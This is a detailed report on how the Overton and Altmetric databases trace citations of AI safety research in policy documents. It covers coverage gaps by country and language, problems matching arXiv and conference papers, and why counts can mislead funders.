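False matches also matter more when the citation count is small. If a database shows five citations and its precision is 98%, there is a 10% chance that at least one is false. At 87% precision, the chance is 50%.

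These calculations assume that errors are independent, but they often aren't. If one ministry puts its references in a format that the software can't read, the database may miss every citation from that ministry. This would hardly affect the count for a large field, but a small field might get most of its citations from a single ministry.

A database's average precision may also be too optimistic for rarely cited work. Imagine 1,000 vaccine papers with 2,000 correct recorded citations and 1,000 AI safety papers with 50. If false matches were spread roughly at random across the papers, each group might pick up 20. Precision would be 99% for the vaccine papers and 71% for the safety papers. These numbers are invented, and real false matches aren't random, since they tend to involve works with similar titles. Still, a company could meet a 98% target overall while doing much worse in a small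 field.

In a small field, someone can check every recorded citation. Opening five policy documents takes an afternoon at most and will expose any false matches and duplicates, but it won't recover the citations that the database missed.

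## Which countries, organisations and languages do the databases cover?

Overton is strongest on English-language documents from the United States, other rich countries and international bodies. It holds far less from Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, and it often misses references in its Chinese and Japanese documents. Altmetric's policy collection is several times smaller, though it includes some documents that Overton lacks.

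### Where Overton's documents come from

Murat and colleagues give the fullest account of coverage, using the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. American sources supplied 40.0% of them. Intergovernmental organisations, such as the United Nations and the World Bank, came next as a group, followed by Spain and Japan. The collection covered 193 countries or regions, but some contributed very little.

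Overton's *How international are your sources* gives several reasons for the imbalance. Think tanks and campaigning groups cluster in London, Washington, New York and Brussels, and some governments put little online. Overton also collects documents from state-level governments in Britain, North America, Australia, New Zealand and parts of Europe, because many of its users want to see local influence. Elsewhere it concentrates on national governments. It would therefore aim to collect a report on AI by a Californian agency, but normally not one by the Indian state of Karnataka. The company admits that it sometimes misses an important source because it doesn't know how a country's system works.

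According to the same help page, international organisations supplied 13% of documents in August 2025, whereas Murat and colleagues put their share at 8.0% two months earlier, probably because they counted different things. Overton's policy document totals are counts of PDFs, according to its *Understanding policy document search results*. A United Nations report published in six languages would therefore add six to Overton's total but only one to Murat and colleagues' total.

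Overton reported 22 million documents in April 2026, an increase of about 12% on the 19.6 million PDFs in the June 2025 copy. Comparing the new total with Murat's 17.5 million instead would overstate the growth, at 26%.

### Which organisations cite research

Governments publish most of the documents in Overton but seldom cite research in them. Think tanks publish far fewer and cite research much more often.

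| Type of source | Sources | Share of all documents | Share of its documents with a recorded reference to research | Number of such documents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 1,136 | 85.7% | 4.7% | 706,000 |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 125 | 8.0% | 20.9% | 293,000 |
| Think tanks | 1,244 | 6.0% | 31.0% | 326,000 |
| Other, mostly repositories | 29 | 0.3% | 68.3% | 36,000 |
| All | 2,534 | 100% | 7.7% | 1,350,000 |

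The percentages are from Murat and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them. Think tanks supply 6% of Overton's documents but about a quarter of those that cite research. A safety paper's citation count may therefore depend a good deal on which think tanks Overton collects.

Murat and colleagues suggest that the figure for governments may be low because officials consult studies without citing them in the final text, or because they don't use much research in the first place. The software may also fail to recognise some references. The data can't show how much each of these contributes, so the low figure doesn't show that officials ignore research.

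References are also spread very unevenly across documents. More than 92% have no recorded reference to research, 99% have 32 or fewer, and one has 14,633. Documents that cite any research average about 18 references. The *International AI Safety Report*, a long review of the evidence, has hundreds. If Overton missed one document like it, a field could lose more citations than if Overton missed thousands of ministerial announcements.

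How often policy documents cite research also depends on their subject. Documents about health, the economy and the environment often cite it, while documents about law rarely do. Those on politics and law are more likely to cite other policy documents. A lot of AI policy is about regulation, so research may reach it through a think-tank or parliamentary report that officials then cite. Only citations between policy documents would show that route.

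Recent documents in Overton are less likely than older ones to contain a recorded reference to research. Murat and colleagues think this is partly because government documents make up a growing share of the collection. A fall in the percentage of documents with such references is therefore poor evidence that policymakers have lost interest in research.

### Why references in other languages go missing

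English accounts for 67.1% of the documents, followed by Spanish (9.3%), French (6.0%) and Japanese (4.1%). English-language documents contain 83.3% of the recorded references to research, so a document with an English version has, on average, about two and a half times as many recorded references as one without.

Some of that difference may be real. But the software was also more likely to miss references in some languages than in others. Suppose a Japanese ministry publishes a report on AI that cites ten works:

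- Four are English-language papers, listed under their original titles.
- Two are English-language papers whose titles the ministry has translated into Japanese.
- Four are articles in Japanese journals, with no DOIs.

Overton has a good chance of finding the first four, because their titles will match Crossref's records. It will probably miss the two with translated titles. Overton's *Documents in different languages* explains that the software often needs at least part of an article's title to confirm a match, and a Japanese translation won't match any title in its publication database. A DOI or a link to the publisher's website would solve the problem.

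Overton could miss citations to the four Japanese articles at two stages. It says that its tests for identifying references work best on Western styles, and warns that it may miss references to local sources, especially in Chinese, Japanese and Arabic documents. Even if the software finds references to these articles, it can't record them as citations to research, because every scholarly work in Overton must have a DOI.

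Overton would then show four of the ten references, and four of the six to English-language safety papers. It could show fewer, since it applies stricter matching thresholds to text that isn't in English.

Language also affects searches by subject. Overton can label the topics of documents in 15 languages, including Chinese and Japanese but not Korean or Arabic. Filtering for documents about artificial intelligence could therefore miss those in Korean, even though South Korea hosted an international AI summit in 2024. Overton translates titles into English, so searching titles for English words should find some of these documents, but searching in Korean would be safer.

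### Can Overton follow safety research into Chinese policy?

The databases' coverage is very limited, and holding a country's documents doesn't ensure that a database records many references. Japan is one of the largest contributors to Overton, yet its documents contain relatively few recorded references of any kind. Murat and colleagues report the same problem for China. They say most of the policy documents from both countries come from local governments, which may write in the local language and cite local research.

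That explanation is hard to reconcile with Overton's statement that, outside a few regions, it focuses on national governments. Perhaps a few local websites supply a very large number of documents. Whatever the reason, the thousands of Chinese documents in Overton may not include any from the national bodies that make AI policy.

Document coverage (the share of relevant documents that a database holds) and recall together make international comparisons misleading. In a hypothetical case, 20 American and 20 Chinese policy documents each cite the same paper on testing AI models. If the database has lower coverage and recall for the Chinese documents, it will show fewer Chinese citations, even though the true numbers are equal.

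| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that cite the paper | 20 | 20 |
| Share of them that the database holds | 80% | 30% |
| Share of references found in the documents it holds | 95% | 40% |
| Citations recorded | about 15 | about 2 |

The user would see seven times as many American citations as Chinese ones, although both countries had cited the paper equally often. The real coverage percentages for Chinese AI policy are unknown, so nobody can correct the count with a standard multiplier.

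A count of zero is even harder to interpret. The Chinese government might not have used the paper, or might have used it in a regulation with no references. A Chinese research institute might have cited it under a translated title. Officials might also have learned about the idea from a Chinese-language article that cited the paper, in which case even a complete record of the policy document's references would show only the Chinese article.

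Citations that Overton finds in Chinese documents are still useful, because a user can open the document and check them. But finding the rest would require someone who reads Chinese to go through the main AI policy documents.

### How much does Altmetric add?

Comparing the total size of the two collections exaggerates Overton's lead, because Altmetric's figure of about 282,000 policy documents in October 2024 included only those that mention research. By Murat's figures, Overton had about 1.35 million such documents in June 2025, nearly five times as many. It also had more than five times as many citations to research.

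The most detailed comparison comes from Finland. Maleki and Holmberg (2022), in *Comparing coverage of policy citations to scientific publications in Overton and Altmetric.com*, looked up social science publications by researchers at Finnish universities and institutes in both databases. They described the same data more fully in *Policy Citations tracked by Overton.io versus Altmetric.com* (2024), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The data cover 18,996 publications from 2011 to 2020, of which 17,582 had DOIs.

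| | Overton | Altmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Publications with at least one policy citation | 4,202 (24%) | 984 (6%) |
| Policy citations | 8,544 | 1,121 |
| Policy citations from Finnish websites | 1,659 | 11 |

The abstracts of both papers give higher percentages, 39% for Overton and 9% for Altmetric. These seem to be mistaken, because they come from dividing by 10,751. The 2022 paper calls this the number of publications, but the later paper's table shows that it is a total of Overton citations. Even 24% and 6% are approximate, because the totals add up each institution's figures and so appear to count some jointly written papers more than once.

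Overton's lead was greatest for Finnish documents, with 914 citations from the Finnish government's publications website against Altmetric's 5. The gap was often small for international bodies. Altmetric was sometimes ahead, with 163 citations from the website of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization against Overton's 148, and 42 from the Norwegian government's website against Overton's 26.

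Overton was usually enough for finding out whether any policy document had cited a paper, because it had a policy citation for 90% of the publications that had one in Altmetric. But on average it had only 56% of Altmetric's individual citations, so it is worth searching both databases to find all the citing documents.

These results cover social science in one country, Finland, which may be unusual. Fang and Zheng (2025), in *Database Selection for Measuring the Policy Impact of Scientific Papers*, compared the databases using about 17 million papers from many disciplines. They also found that Overton had more documents and citations, and that only a small portion of the documents appeared in both databases. They concluded that neither database can easily replace the other.

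The two databases share few sources as well. In the Finnish data, 566 sources supplied citations only to Overton, 30 only to Altmetric and 56 to both. Murat, Noyons and Costas (2023) also found little overlap between the organisations that the two companies track. They suggest that the companies may define policy documents slightly differently, and call on them to be more open about their definitions. If only one company counts an AI advocacy group as a policy source, a safety paper cited by that group will have different citation counts in the two databases, even if both match every reference correctly.

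Altmetric also has geographical gaps. *A pesquisa científica mencionada em documentos político institucionais brasileiros*, a study of Brazilian policy documents, found only 380 in Altmetric that mentioned research, 131 of them from the Ministry of Health. The study suggests that Altmetric tracked few Brazilian organisations because it had concentrated on North America and Europe. A collection with such a large share of health documents would be of little help in tracing AI research into Brazilian policy.

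### Why the two databases can disagree about a document's country

Altmetric assigns a document to the place where its publisher is based, while Overton puts international organisations and European Union bodies in separate categories. In the Finnish data, Altmetric's leading countries were Luxembourg, Switzerland and Italy. Luxembourg's 203 citations match the number from the EU's Publications Office, which is based there. The World Health Organization is based in Switzerland and the Food and Agriculture Organization in Italy. A funder who didn't know how Altmetric assigns countries might mistake Luxembourg's count for a sign that its government was unusually interested in Finnish social science.

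Copies of a report on other websites can also lead databases to list it under the wrong country. Maleki and Holmberg traced the citations to one article on social mobility, which the United Nations' *Human Development Report 2019* cited. Altmetric found a copy of the report on a Latin American website and listed it under Panama. Overton listed the report under the United Nations Development Programme, and also listed what appears to be the same report under the government of Uganda. A user counting countries could conclude that both Panama and Uganda had cited the article.

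AI safety reports that several governments sign or republish could cause the same problem. Before claiming that a paper has reached five countries, a researcher should check that the five documents have different titles and authors.

### Documents that disappeared or never appeared

Overton can collect only what someone has put online. According to its *'Low' priority data notes*, many older policy documents were never on the web, and others disappeared when agencies closed or merged or think tanks shut down. The company considers its data good enough for most purposes back to 2015. For 2009 to 2015, it advises users to control for sources by comparing the same set of organisations from year to year. It urges particular caution with earlier data.

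This affects AI safety less than older fields because most government documents on AI safety date from 2015 or later. Government reorganisations are a bigger concern, since they can break links or move documents to new websites. In 2025, for example, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Overton says it looks for sources that seem inactive and checks them for broken links, but it can't recover a report that a ministry deleted before anyone had collected it.

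Copies disappear as well. By March 2023, the Latin American copy of the *Human Development Report* had gone, so Altmetric's link no longer worked.

A lot of influential writing never becomes public. Officials write briefings for ministers, and security agencies produce classified assessments. A government institute may test an unreleased AI model and share the results only with the company and a few officials. Safety research could shape all of this work without receiving a policy citation. Murat and colleagues recommend interviewing policymakers to learn about research they used but didn't cite. People forget where an idea came from, but interviews can still provide information about decisions that left no public document.

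### Do the databases include the bodies that matter for AI safety?

A database that covers government well in general may still cover a new technology poorly. Hicks, Kingsley and Souweidane's *Tracking academic contributions to policymaking for autonomous vehicles* (2022) looked at policy on driverless cars, one of the earlier areas of AI regulation. According to Maleki and Holmberg, it criticised Overton's coverage of sources in that field. Overton has roughly doubled its number of sources since the end of 2020, so some gaps may have closed, but the criticism is still a good reason to check its coverage of each important AI body.

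Overton defines a source by its website. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department but has its own website, separate from the main gov.uk site. Even if Overton lists gov.uk as a source, it may not collect the institute's reports.

These institutes also produce research, and they can inflate their citation counts by citing it in their own policy documents. In the Finnish study, 66% of publications from the Natural Resources Institute had a policy citation in Overton, compared with 24% overall. Overton also treats that institute as a government source, and its documents supplied 250 of the citations to Finnish research. Some of these were presumably self-citations. An AI security institute that cited its own technical papers in its policy reports would inflate its count in the same way.

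The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, is part of the European Commission. Overton holds many documents from the EU's Publications Office, but the AI Office also posts material on the Commission's website. A user would need to check Overton for both sources.

Overton leaves out documents behind a paywall, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells most of its standards. Overton would therefore usually not record the research cited in an ISO standard on AI. NIST, the American standards agency, publishes its AI guidance free of charge, so Overton could collect it. A difference between the two bodies' citation counts in Overton might reflect only that NIST's documents are free.

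The international AI summits are harder to track because the host changes. Britain held the first in 2023, followed by South Korea, France and India. Each host may put the documents on a different website, and a site built for one summit may not last. Missing the declarations may matter little for citation tracing, since they are short political statements that seldom refer to research. Background reports prepared for a summit are more likely to have references, so they are worth looking for separately.

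Neither company seems to say on its public pages whether it covers all these bodies. Users with an Overton account can check its index of sources, which they can browse by country. Altmetric makes some of the information public. For example, its *New policy sources* (2023) lists the organisations it added that July.

The database may be missing some publications from an organisation that appears in the index. A quick test is to search for the titles of a few recent reports from the organisation's website, preferably ones with long reference lists. If the reports are missing, customers can ask Overton to add the source.

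## Which kinds of AI safety publication can the databases detect?

Overton can normally detect citations to journal articles, some conference papers and the think-tank reports in its own collection. It will probably miss most citations to papers that exist only on arXiv. Altmetric should record citations to these papers if the policy document links to them, but it holds far fewer policy documents than Overton. Neither database is likely to record a citation to a company's safety report or a forum post.

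### Does Overton still miss arXiv-only papers?

Overton can't match research that is missing from Crossref, unless Overton holds the work as a policy document. This is a serious problem for papers that are only on arXiv, with no journal or proceedings version. Their DOIs are registered with DataCite, so a Crossref search won't find them, however carefully the policy document cites them.

Overton had not announced any change to this rule by June 2026, but its software may detect an arXiv DOI when a policy document links to one.

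Overton could also find arXiv papers through OpenAlex, which it already uses for author and funder information. DataCite's *TIB PID Day 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAlex now includes more than 98 million DataCite records, some of them for preprints. But Overton doesn't say that it uses OpenAlex to identify references.

An exception for DOI links would rarely help, because people usually cite arXiv papers by arXiv number or a link to the abstract page rather than by DOI. Users can't search Overton by arXiv number, since its *Search for scholarly articles cited in policy* lists only DOIs, PubMed numbers, ISBNs and ORCIDs. Anyone with an account can test the rule by searching for the arXiv-issued DOIs of a few arXiv-only papers that a government report definitely cites.

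Altmetric can track arXiv-only papers, especially when a policy document links to the abstract page. It handles safety researchers' papers better than Overton does, but Overton has more of the policy documents that might cite them.

Preprint servers differ in whether they register DOIs with Crossref. SSRN, a working-paper repository, does so, according to its help page *What is a DOI and how does it help my research?* Suppose ten government reports each cite the same two papers on auditing AI models, one posted on SSRN by a lawyer and the other on arXiv by a computer scientist. Overton could record ten citations for the lawyer's paper and none for the computer scientist's.

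### Preprints that later appear in a journal

Many arXiv papers later get a Crossref record, when a journal publishes them. For example, the arXiv page for the study of Overton by Murat and colleagues lists two DOIs, one that arXiv issued through DataCite and one from the *Journal of Data and Information Science*.

If a policy document cited the arXiv version, Overton's software would search Crossref for the title, find the journal article, and probably record the citation under the journal's DOI. A user who searched Overton for the arXiv DOI would then find nothing. The published DOI is therefore the more important one to search for any paper with two versions.

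Detection depends on whether a publication is in Crossref when Overton processes the report that cites it. If a ministry cites a preprint in March, Overton processes the report in April, and a journal publishes the paper in November, Crossref has no record to match in April. Overton doesn't say whether it later searches again for references it couldn't match. If it doesn't, the citation will stay missing even after the work is in Crossref. I expect this to affect AI more than slower fields, because reports on AI tend to cite very recent work.

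Authors also change titles between preprint and journal article, which makes a match less likely. Crossref's *Discovering relationships between preprints and journal articles* describes software designed to link the two versions despite such changes. The software scores the similarity of the titles, authors and years, then averages the three scores. The year score is 1 if the article came out between one year before the preprint and three years after it, and 0 otherwise.

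Suppose the authors are the same but the titles score 0.7 because the journal asked for a reworded title. If the article came out within three years, the average is (0.7 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.9. If it took four years, the average is (0.7 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.57, and the software would be much more likely to reject the match.

Crossref tested the method on 3,000 journal articles, half of which had known preprints, and measured 99% precision and 95% recall. It then ran the software on about 1.05 million preprints and found 627,000 links to journal articles. Publishers and preprint servers had reported fewer than half of the links in the combined dataset, so anyone who relies only on reported links will miss many published versions. Crossref (2026) released an updated dataset in February 2026.

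Crossref's work covers only preprints registered with Crossref, which excludes those on arXiv. COMET (2025), a project to improve publication records, has released 738,474 links between arXiv preprints and published versions in Crossref. arXiv hosts more than two million papers in all subjects, so COMET found a published version for at most about 37% of them. Some of the rest may have been published at conferences that don't register papers with Crossref.

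### Which conferences register their papers with Crossref?

In computer science, a paper at a leading conference often counts for as much as a journal article. The three largest machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing. These conferences differ in how they handle DOIs.

ACL papers are the type Overton is most likely to detect. *Adding DOIs*, a guide for the people who run ACL's online archive, tells them to upload each official event's DOIs to Crossref. ACL has used its current DOI format since 2016 and used a different prefix before then.

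At least some NeurIPS papers have DOIs. The bookseller's listings of the proceedings include DOIs for Benade, Halpern and Psomas (2022) and Douch, Ebel and colleagues (2024), but not the agency that registered them. If the agency was Crossref, Overton could match both papers. The listings also don't show whether papers from before 2022 have DOIs.

ICML papers look harder to match. Their publisher, PMLR, gives each paper a permanent web address, but PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* does not mention DOIs. Entries in the 2025 volume, *Proceedings of the 42nd International Conference on Machine Learning*, have volume and page numbers instead of DOIs. ICLR has its own proceedings site with volumes for 2024 to 2026, but it is unclear whether those papers have DOIs. Readers can check a particular paper by looking up its title in Crossref's free search.

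A paper can therefore pass peer review at ICML and still be as hard for Overton to detect as an unreviewed paper. Altmetric may also miss the citation if a policy document links to the official version on PMLR's site, because Altmetric generally needs an identifier in the page's code. A link to the same paper's arXiv page should work.

### Company reports, think-tank papers and forum posts

AI companies publish a lot of safety evidence in system cards, which are reports on what a new model can do and how the company tested it. A company normally puts a system card on its own website without a DOI, so Overton won't find it in Crossref. Overton could still record citations to a system card if it held the card as a policy document, but an AI developer doesn't fit Overton's definition of a policy-focused body.

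Altmetric can't track a system card that has no identifier. A government could base a chapter on one without adding to the company's citation count. If the company also posts the card on arXiv, Altmetric may record the citation, but only if the government links to the arXiv copy.

Think-tank reports are the only grey literature that Overton handles well, because it can record citations from other policy documents to any report it has collected, even one without a DOI. Altmetric also includes white papers and reports, but they need an identifier, according to IUPUI's *Research Metrics in Altmetric*.

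Some publications belong to two categories. The British government published the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which is also on arXiv. Overton can record citations to the government's copy if that copy is in its database, even though it can't match the arXiv copy through Crossref. A research group that publishes through a government body or think tank may therefore get a higher citation count than one that posts the same work only on arXiv.

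Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum normally have no registered identifier, so neither database can record citations to them. Researchers who build their own lists of safety work sometimes leave posts out too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, excluded blog posts because such posts usually lack useful metadata. If a post later becomes a journal article under another title, earlier citations to the post won't count towards the article.

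The table assumes that the database holds the policy document containing the reference.

| Type of publication | Overton | Altmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Yes, if Crossref indexes it | Yes |
| ACL conference paper | Yes | Yes |
| NeurIPS paper | Probably, if it has a Crossref DOI | Yes, by its DOI or a link to an arXiv copy |
| ICML paper | Probably not | Probably only by a link to an arXiv copy |
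| ICLR paper | Unclear | By a link to an arXiv copy, otherwise unclear |
| SSRN working paper | Yes, if it has a Crossref DOI | Yes |
| arXiv-only paper | Not from a written reference, but perhaps from a DOI link | Yes, if the document links to it |
| Preprint with a later journal version | Usually, under the journal's DOI | Yes, by a link or a match to the journal version |
| Company report or system card | No | Only if it has an identifier |
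| Think-tank or institute report | Yes, if Overton has collected it | Only if it has an identifier |
| LessWrong or Alignment Forum post | No | No |

"Yes" means only that the database can record the citation. Either database can still miss a journal article if the reference to it is badly written.

### How much of the research is hard to detect?

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on what people cite to AI regulators. It covers 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to American federal agencies. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles in these comments, 1,867 (41.9%) were to papers that were still preprints when cited.

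The comments cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) had since appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. If every preprint had received the same number of citations, about 24% of all the research citations would have gone to papers with no peer-reviewed version. That is only a rough guide to what Overton would miss, because Overton could match some of these preprints, such as those on SSRN, but not peer-reviewed papers from conferences that don't use Crossref.

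Tran and colleagues also had limited success with Crossref. They took a DOI or arXiv number directly from 2,504 citations. For the others, they searched Crossref using the text of the reference, much as Overton does, and accepted 770 matches. If these figures come from the same 4,451 citations, Crossref identified only about 40% of the references without an identifier. Overton may accept weaker matches and find more, but Tran and colleagues had to combine Crossref with OpenAlex, arXiv and two other databases to get reasonably complete records.

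Company research seems especially hard to detect. When businesses cited their own research in these comments, 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a pattern for others to investigate.

These comments are submissions to government, and agencies may rely on different research in their own documents. Tran and colleagues compare their 41.9% figure with Suh and Byrne's finding that preprints rose from 5% of citations in 2015 to 40% in 2024. They say that finding is about AI policy documents, but it concerns academic papers on AI policy rather than government documents.

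In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched Web of Science for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy", but did not examine official policy documents. When their tables for the United States, Europe and South Korea are added together, the share of papers that cited at least one arXiv preprint rises from about 4% in 2015 to 38% in 2024. A paper with 60 references counted even if only one of them was an arXiv preprint.

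Suh and colleagues mention in passing that two official American documents, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the *AI Risk Management Framework*, cite preprints, but they don't say how many. Their figures show that preprints have become normal among academics who write about AI policy, but don't measure how often governments cite preprints.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh began with the 383 papers from their earlier review, which they had found mainly through Web of Science and Scopus. They then added 1,397 papers from 35 safety laboratories and from individual researchers, so nearly four-fifths of their final list of 1,780 came from this second search. Many of the added papers may have journal or conference versions, so this isn't the share that Overton would miss. But it suggests that a funder who starts from a commercial index will leave out most of the field before searching a policy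 database.

### Counting the matchable works in a real bibliography

The 61 references in Tran and colleagues' own paper give an idea of how these problems combine. The paper is an academic one on AI regulation, so a government report might cite a different mix, perhaps with more company reports and fewer journal articles.

| Type of reference | Number | Could Overton match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article, book or conference paper with a publisher's DOI | 28 | Yes |
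| Journal article or book with no DOI in the reference | 10 | Probably, in most cases |
| Conference paper with no DOI in the reference | 3 | Uncertain |
| Preprint on SocArXiv, a social science server | 1 | Uncertain |
| Paper listed only on arXiv | 10 | No |
| Law, government document or government web page | 7 | Only as a policy-to-policy citation |
| Report by a campaign group | 1 | Only as a policy-to-policy citation |
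| Software | 1 | No |

Excluding the last three rows leaves 52 references to research. At least 28 of them (54%) are matchable, meaning they have a record in a register that Overton searches. If all 14 probable and uncertain cases are also matchable, the total is 42 (81%). The true figure is probably nearer 42 than 28, because most of the 14 are journal articles and books from established publishers.

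The works about AI are harder to match than the rest. Of the 52 research references, 17 have AI or large language models in the title, and six of those (35%) are only on arXiv. The other 35 are mostly about politics and regulation, and only four of them (11%) are only on arXiv. Between 7 and 11 of the 17 AI works (41% to 65%) can be matched, compared with 60% to 89% of the others. The sample is small, but it shows how a database could do well on a document overall while missing many of the references that an AI researcher cares about.

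None of the ten arXiv-only references includes a DOI, so Overton would probably miss all of them even if it reads DOI links. Five include a link to the paper's abstract page, so Altmetric should be able to record those, and perhaps the other five if it recognises printed arXiv numbers.

If a policy document had the same bibliography and Overton found 95% of the matchable works, Overton would record 27 to 40 of the 52 research references (51% to 77%). Even the top of that range is below the company's 80% target.

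### Why two research agendas can't be compared by their counts

Suppose policy documents cite two research agendas 100 times each. One studies bias in automated decisions and publishes mostly in journals, so 80 of its citations go to matchable works. The other studies deception by AI models and publishes mostly on arXiv, so only 20 of its citations do. The number of citations that Overton records is:

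- Recorded citations = true citations × share going to matchable works × recall on matchable works

With 95% recall, Overton records 76 citations for the bias research and 19 for the deception research. A funder would see a fourfold difference between two agendas that policymakers had cited equally often. The ranking can even be reversed, as the last column shows.

| | Bias research | Deception research | Deception research with three times the citations |
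|---|---|---|---|
| True citations | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Citations to matchable works | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Recorded citations | 76 | 19 | 57 |

These numbers are invented, but real fields also publish in different places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared AI safety with AI ethics, which deals more with harms such as unfair treatment. They took all 1,770 of their ethics papers from two peer-reviewed conferences, AIES and FAccT, whose papers generally have publishers' DOIs. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they had to collect many of their safety papers from laboratories and individuals. If Overton showed more policy citations for the ethics papers, some of the difference could arise because more of those papers have DOIs.

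A funder could try to correct for this by dividing each count by the share of citations that Overton can detect. For the deception research, that would be 19 ÷ (0.20 × 0.95) = 100. But this requires knowing the share of citations that go to matchable works, and a list of publications shows only the share of papers that are matchable. For example, half of the deception papers might be in journals, while policymakers mostly cite one famous arXiv paper. Using 50% instead of 20% would give an estimate of 40 citations, far below the true 100.

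The same problem affects comparisons over time. If the deception researchers began publishing in journals and 80% of their citations went to matchable works, their count would rise from 19 to 76 even if the true number of citations stayed the same. A funder might wrongly credit a new outreach programme for the increase.

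## What have studies of AI and computing research in policy documents found?

Policy documents rarely cite computing research. In the largest study of this, policy documents in Overton cited fewer than 1% of papers in mathematics and computer science, compared with about 12% in the social sciences and humanities. Nobody seems to have published a study of how often policy documents cite AI safety research, so the best evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

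### What do AI policy documents cite?

Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to find policy documents about AI and examined the research articles those documents cite. The number of AI policy documents has risen substantially since 2018, with the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organisations in the lead. The United States was also the hub for producing and funding the cited research, and other rich countries and China had notable roles. The cited articles came mostly from journals with a high impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles), such as *Nature* and *Science*.

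The American lead would appear in most Overton searches, because American sources supply two-fifths of the collection. A fairer comparison would use the share of each country's documents that concern AI. Suppose Overton held 400,000 American documents, 4,000 of them about AI, and 20,000 from Singapore, 600 of them about AI. The United States would have more AI documents, but 3% of Singapore's documents would be about AI, compared with only 1% of America's.

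Repeating this calculation for each year would show whether the number of AI documents grew faster than the rest of the collection. It probably did, since many governments published their first national AI strategies around 2018.

### Do policymakers really prefer *Nature* and *Science*?

Policymakers may favour famous journals, or Overton may be missing research published elsewhere, since it identifies references mainly through Crossref. In an invented example, AI policy documents contain 1,000 references to research, and Overton finds 95% of the references to journal articles and none of the others.

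| Where the cited work appeared | True references | Recorded by Overton |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | 60 (6%) | 57 (10%) |
| Other journals | 540 (54%) | 513 (90%) |
| arXiv only | 300 (30%) | 0 |
| ICML | 100 (10%) | 0 |

The two famous journals' share of the references rises from 6% to 10%, while arXiv, which has five times as many references as the two combined, disappears. The gap could be even wider, because Overton may count a citation to a paper's arXiv copy as a citation to *Nature* if *Nature* later published the paper.

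There is good evidence that policy documents favour these journals over others. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, studied papers published since 2015 and cited by intergovernmental organisations. These organisations had cited 6.9% of the papers in *Nature* and 4.2% of those in *Science*, against an average of 0.71% across all journals. Missing arXiv papers can't explain this difference, because the comparison is only among journals.

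But those figures cover every subject, so the preference isn't specific to AI. Some specialist journals had much higher percentages, including *Environmental Research Letters* at 24% and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* at 67.5%. The figures also don't show whether policymakers prefer *Nature* to arXiv or to a machine-learning conference.

Policymakers may not choose AI research by its academic standing. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) points out that the *International AI Safety Report* doesn't require its sources to be peer-reviewed. The report's criteria are a source's originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. The paper also notes that NeurIPS ranks seventh among all scientific venues on a Google Scholar measure of recent citations. If policymakers did choose research by academic standing, they should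 cite NeurIPS papers often, and a very low rank for NeurIPS in Overton's data would suggest that the database was missing some of those citations.

Researchers could settle the matter by drawing a random sample of AI policy documents, listing every research reference by hand, and noting where each work had appeared by the time it was cited. They could then compare the resulting ranking of journals, conferences and preprint servers with Overton's ranking for the same documents. If *Nature* and *Science* came near the top of both lists, policymakers would indeed favour them. If arXiv overtook them in the handmade list, much of the two journals' prominence would come from how Overton matches references.

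Documents in Overton that cite research average about 18 references, so a sample of 50 might contain around 900 references. Counting each journal or conference only once per document could prevent one very long report from dominating the results.

### How often do policy documents cite computing papers?

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, looked for 18.3 million publications in the references of the 2.73 million policy documents that Overton held in June 2020. The publications dated from 2010 to 2019, had DOIs and appeared in Web of Science. Of these, 3.9% had at least one policy citation.

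| Field | Share with a policy citation | Average citations per cited paper |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.34% | 3.64 |
| Life and earth sciences | 5.96% | 2.11 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.72% | 1.89 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% | 1.81 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.62% | 1.44 |

An algorithm assigned papers to these fields by grouping those on similar topics. A paper on AI regulation could therefore count as social science even if a computer scientist wrote it. Fang and colleagues also found large differences between topics within each field, so 0.93% is only a rough guide to any one branch of AI.

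It is still useful for setting expectations. If a foundation funded 80 technical papers on AI safety and 20 papers on AI governance, then at the average rates for computer science and social science, about 0.7 of the technical papers and 2.5 of the governance papers would have a policy citation. Governance papers would make up a fifth of the total but about three-quarters of those with citations. A foundation that judged its grants on this basis might stop funding technical research that was cited in policy documents as often as computing research usually is.

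Only 0.43% of conference papers had a policy citation, compared with 4.38% of journal articles and 8.06% of review articles. Missing DOIs can't explain the gap, because every publication in the study had one. Subject must explain much of it, since many conference papers are in computing and engineering. But 0.43% is below the average for either field, so conference papers are probably less likely to be cited than journal articles on similar subjects. Even if Overton could match every ICML paper, it might find few policy citations to them.

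*Science as a Public Good* (2021) compares the papers cited in government documents, news stories and American patents. Computer science had a much larger relative presence in patents than in the other two, while the social sciences showed the opposite pattern. A low count of policy citations therefore doesn't mean that nobody outside universities uses the work. Companies can also adopt a safety technique without patenting it, and its use would then appear in neither kind of citation.

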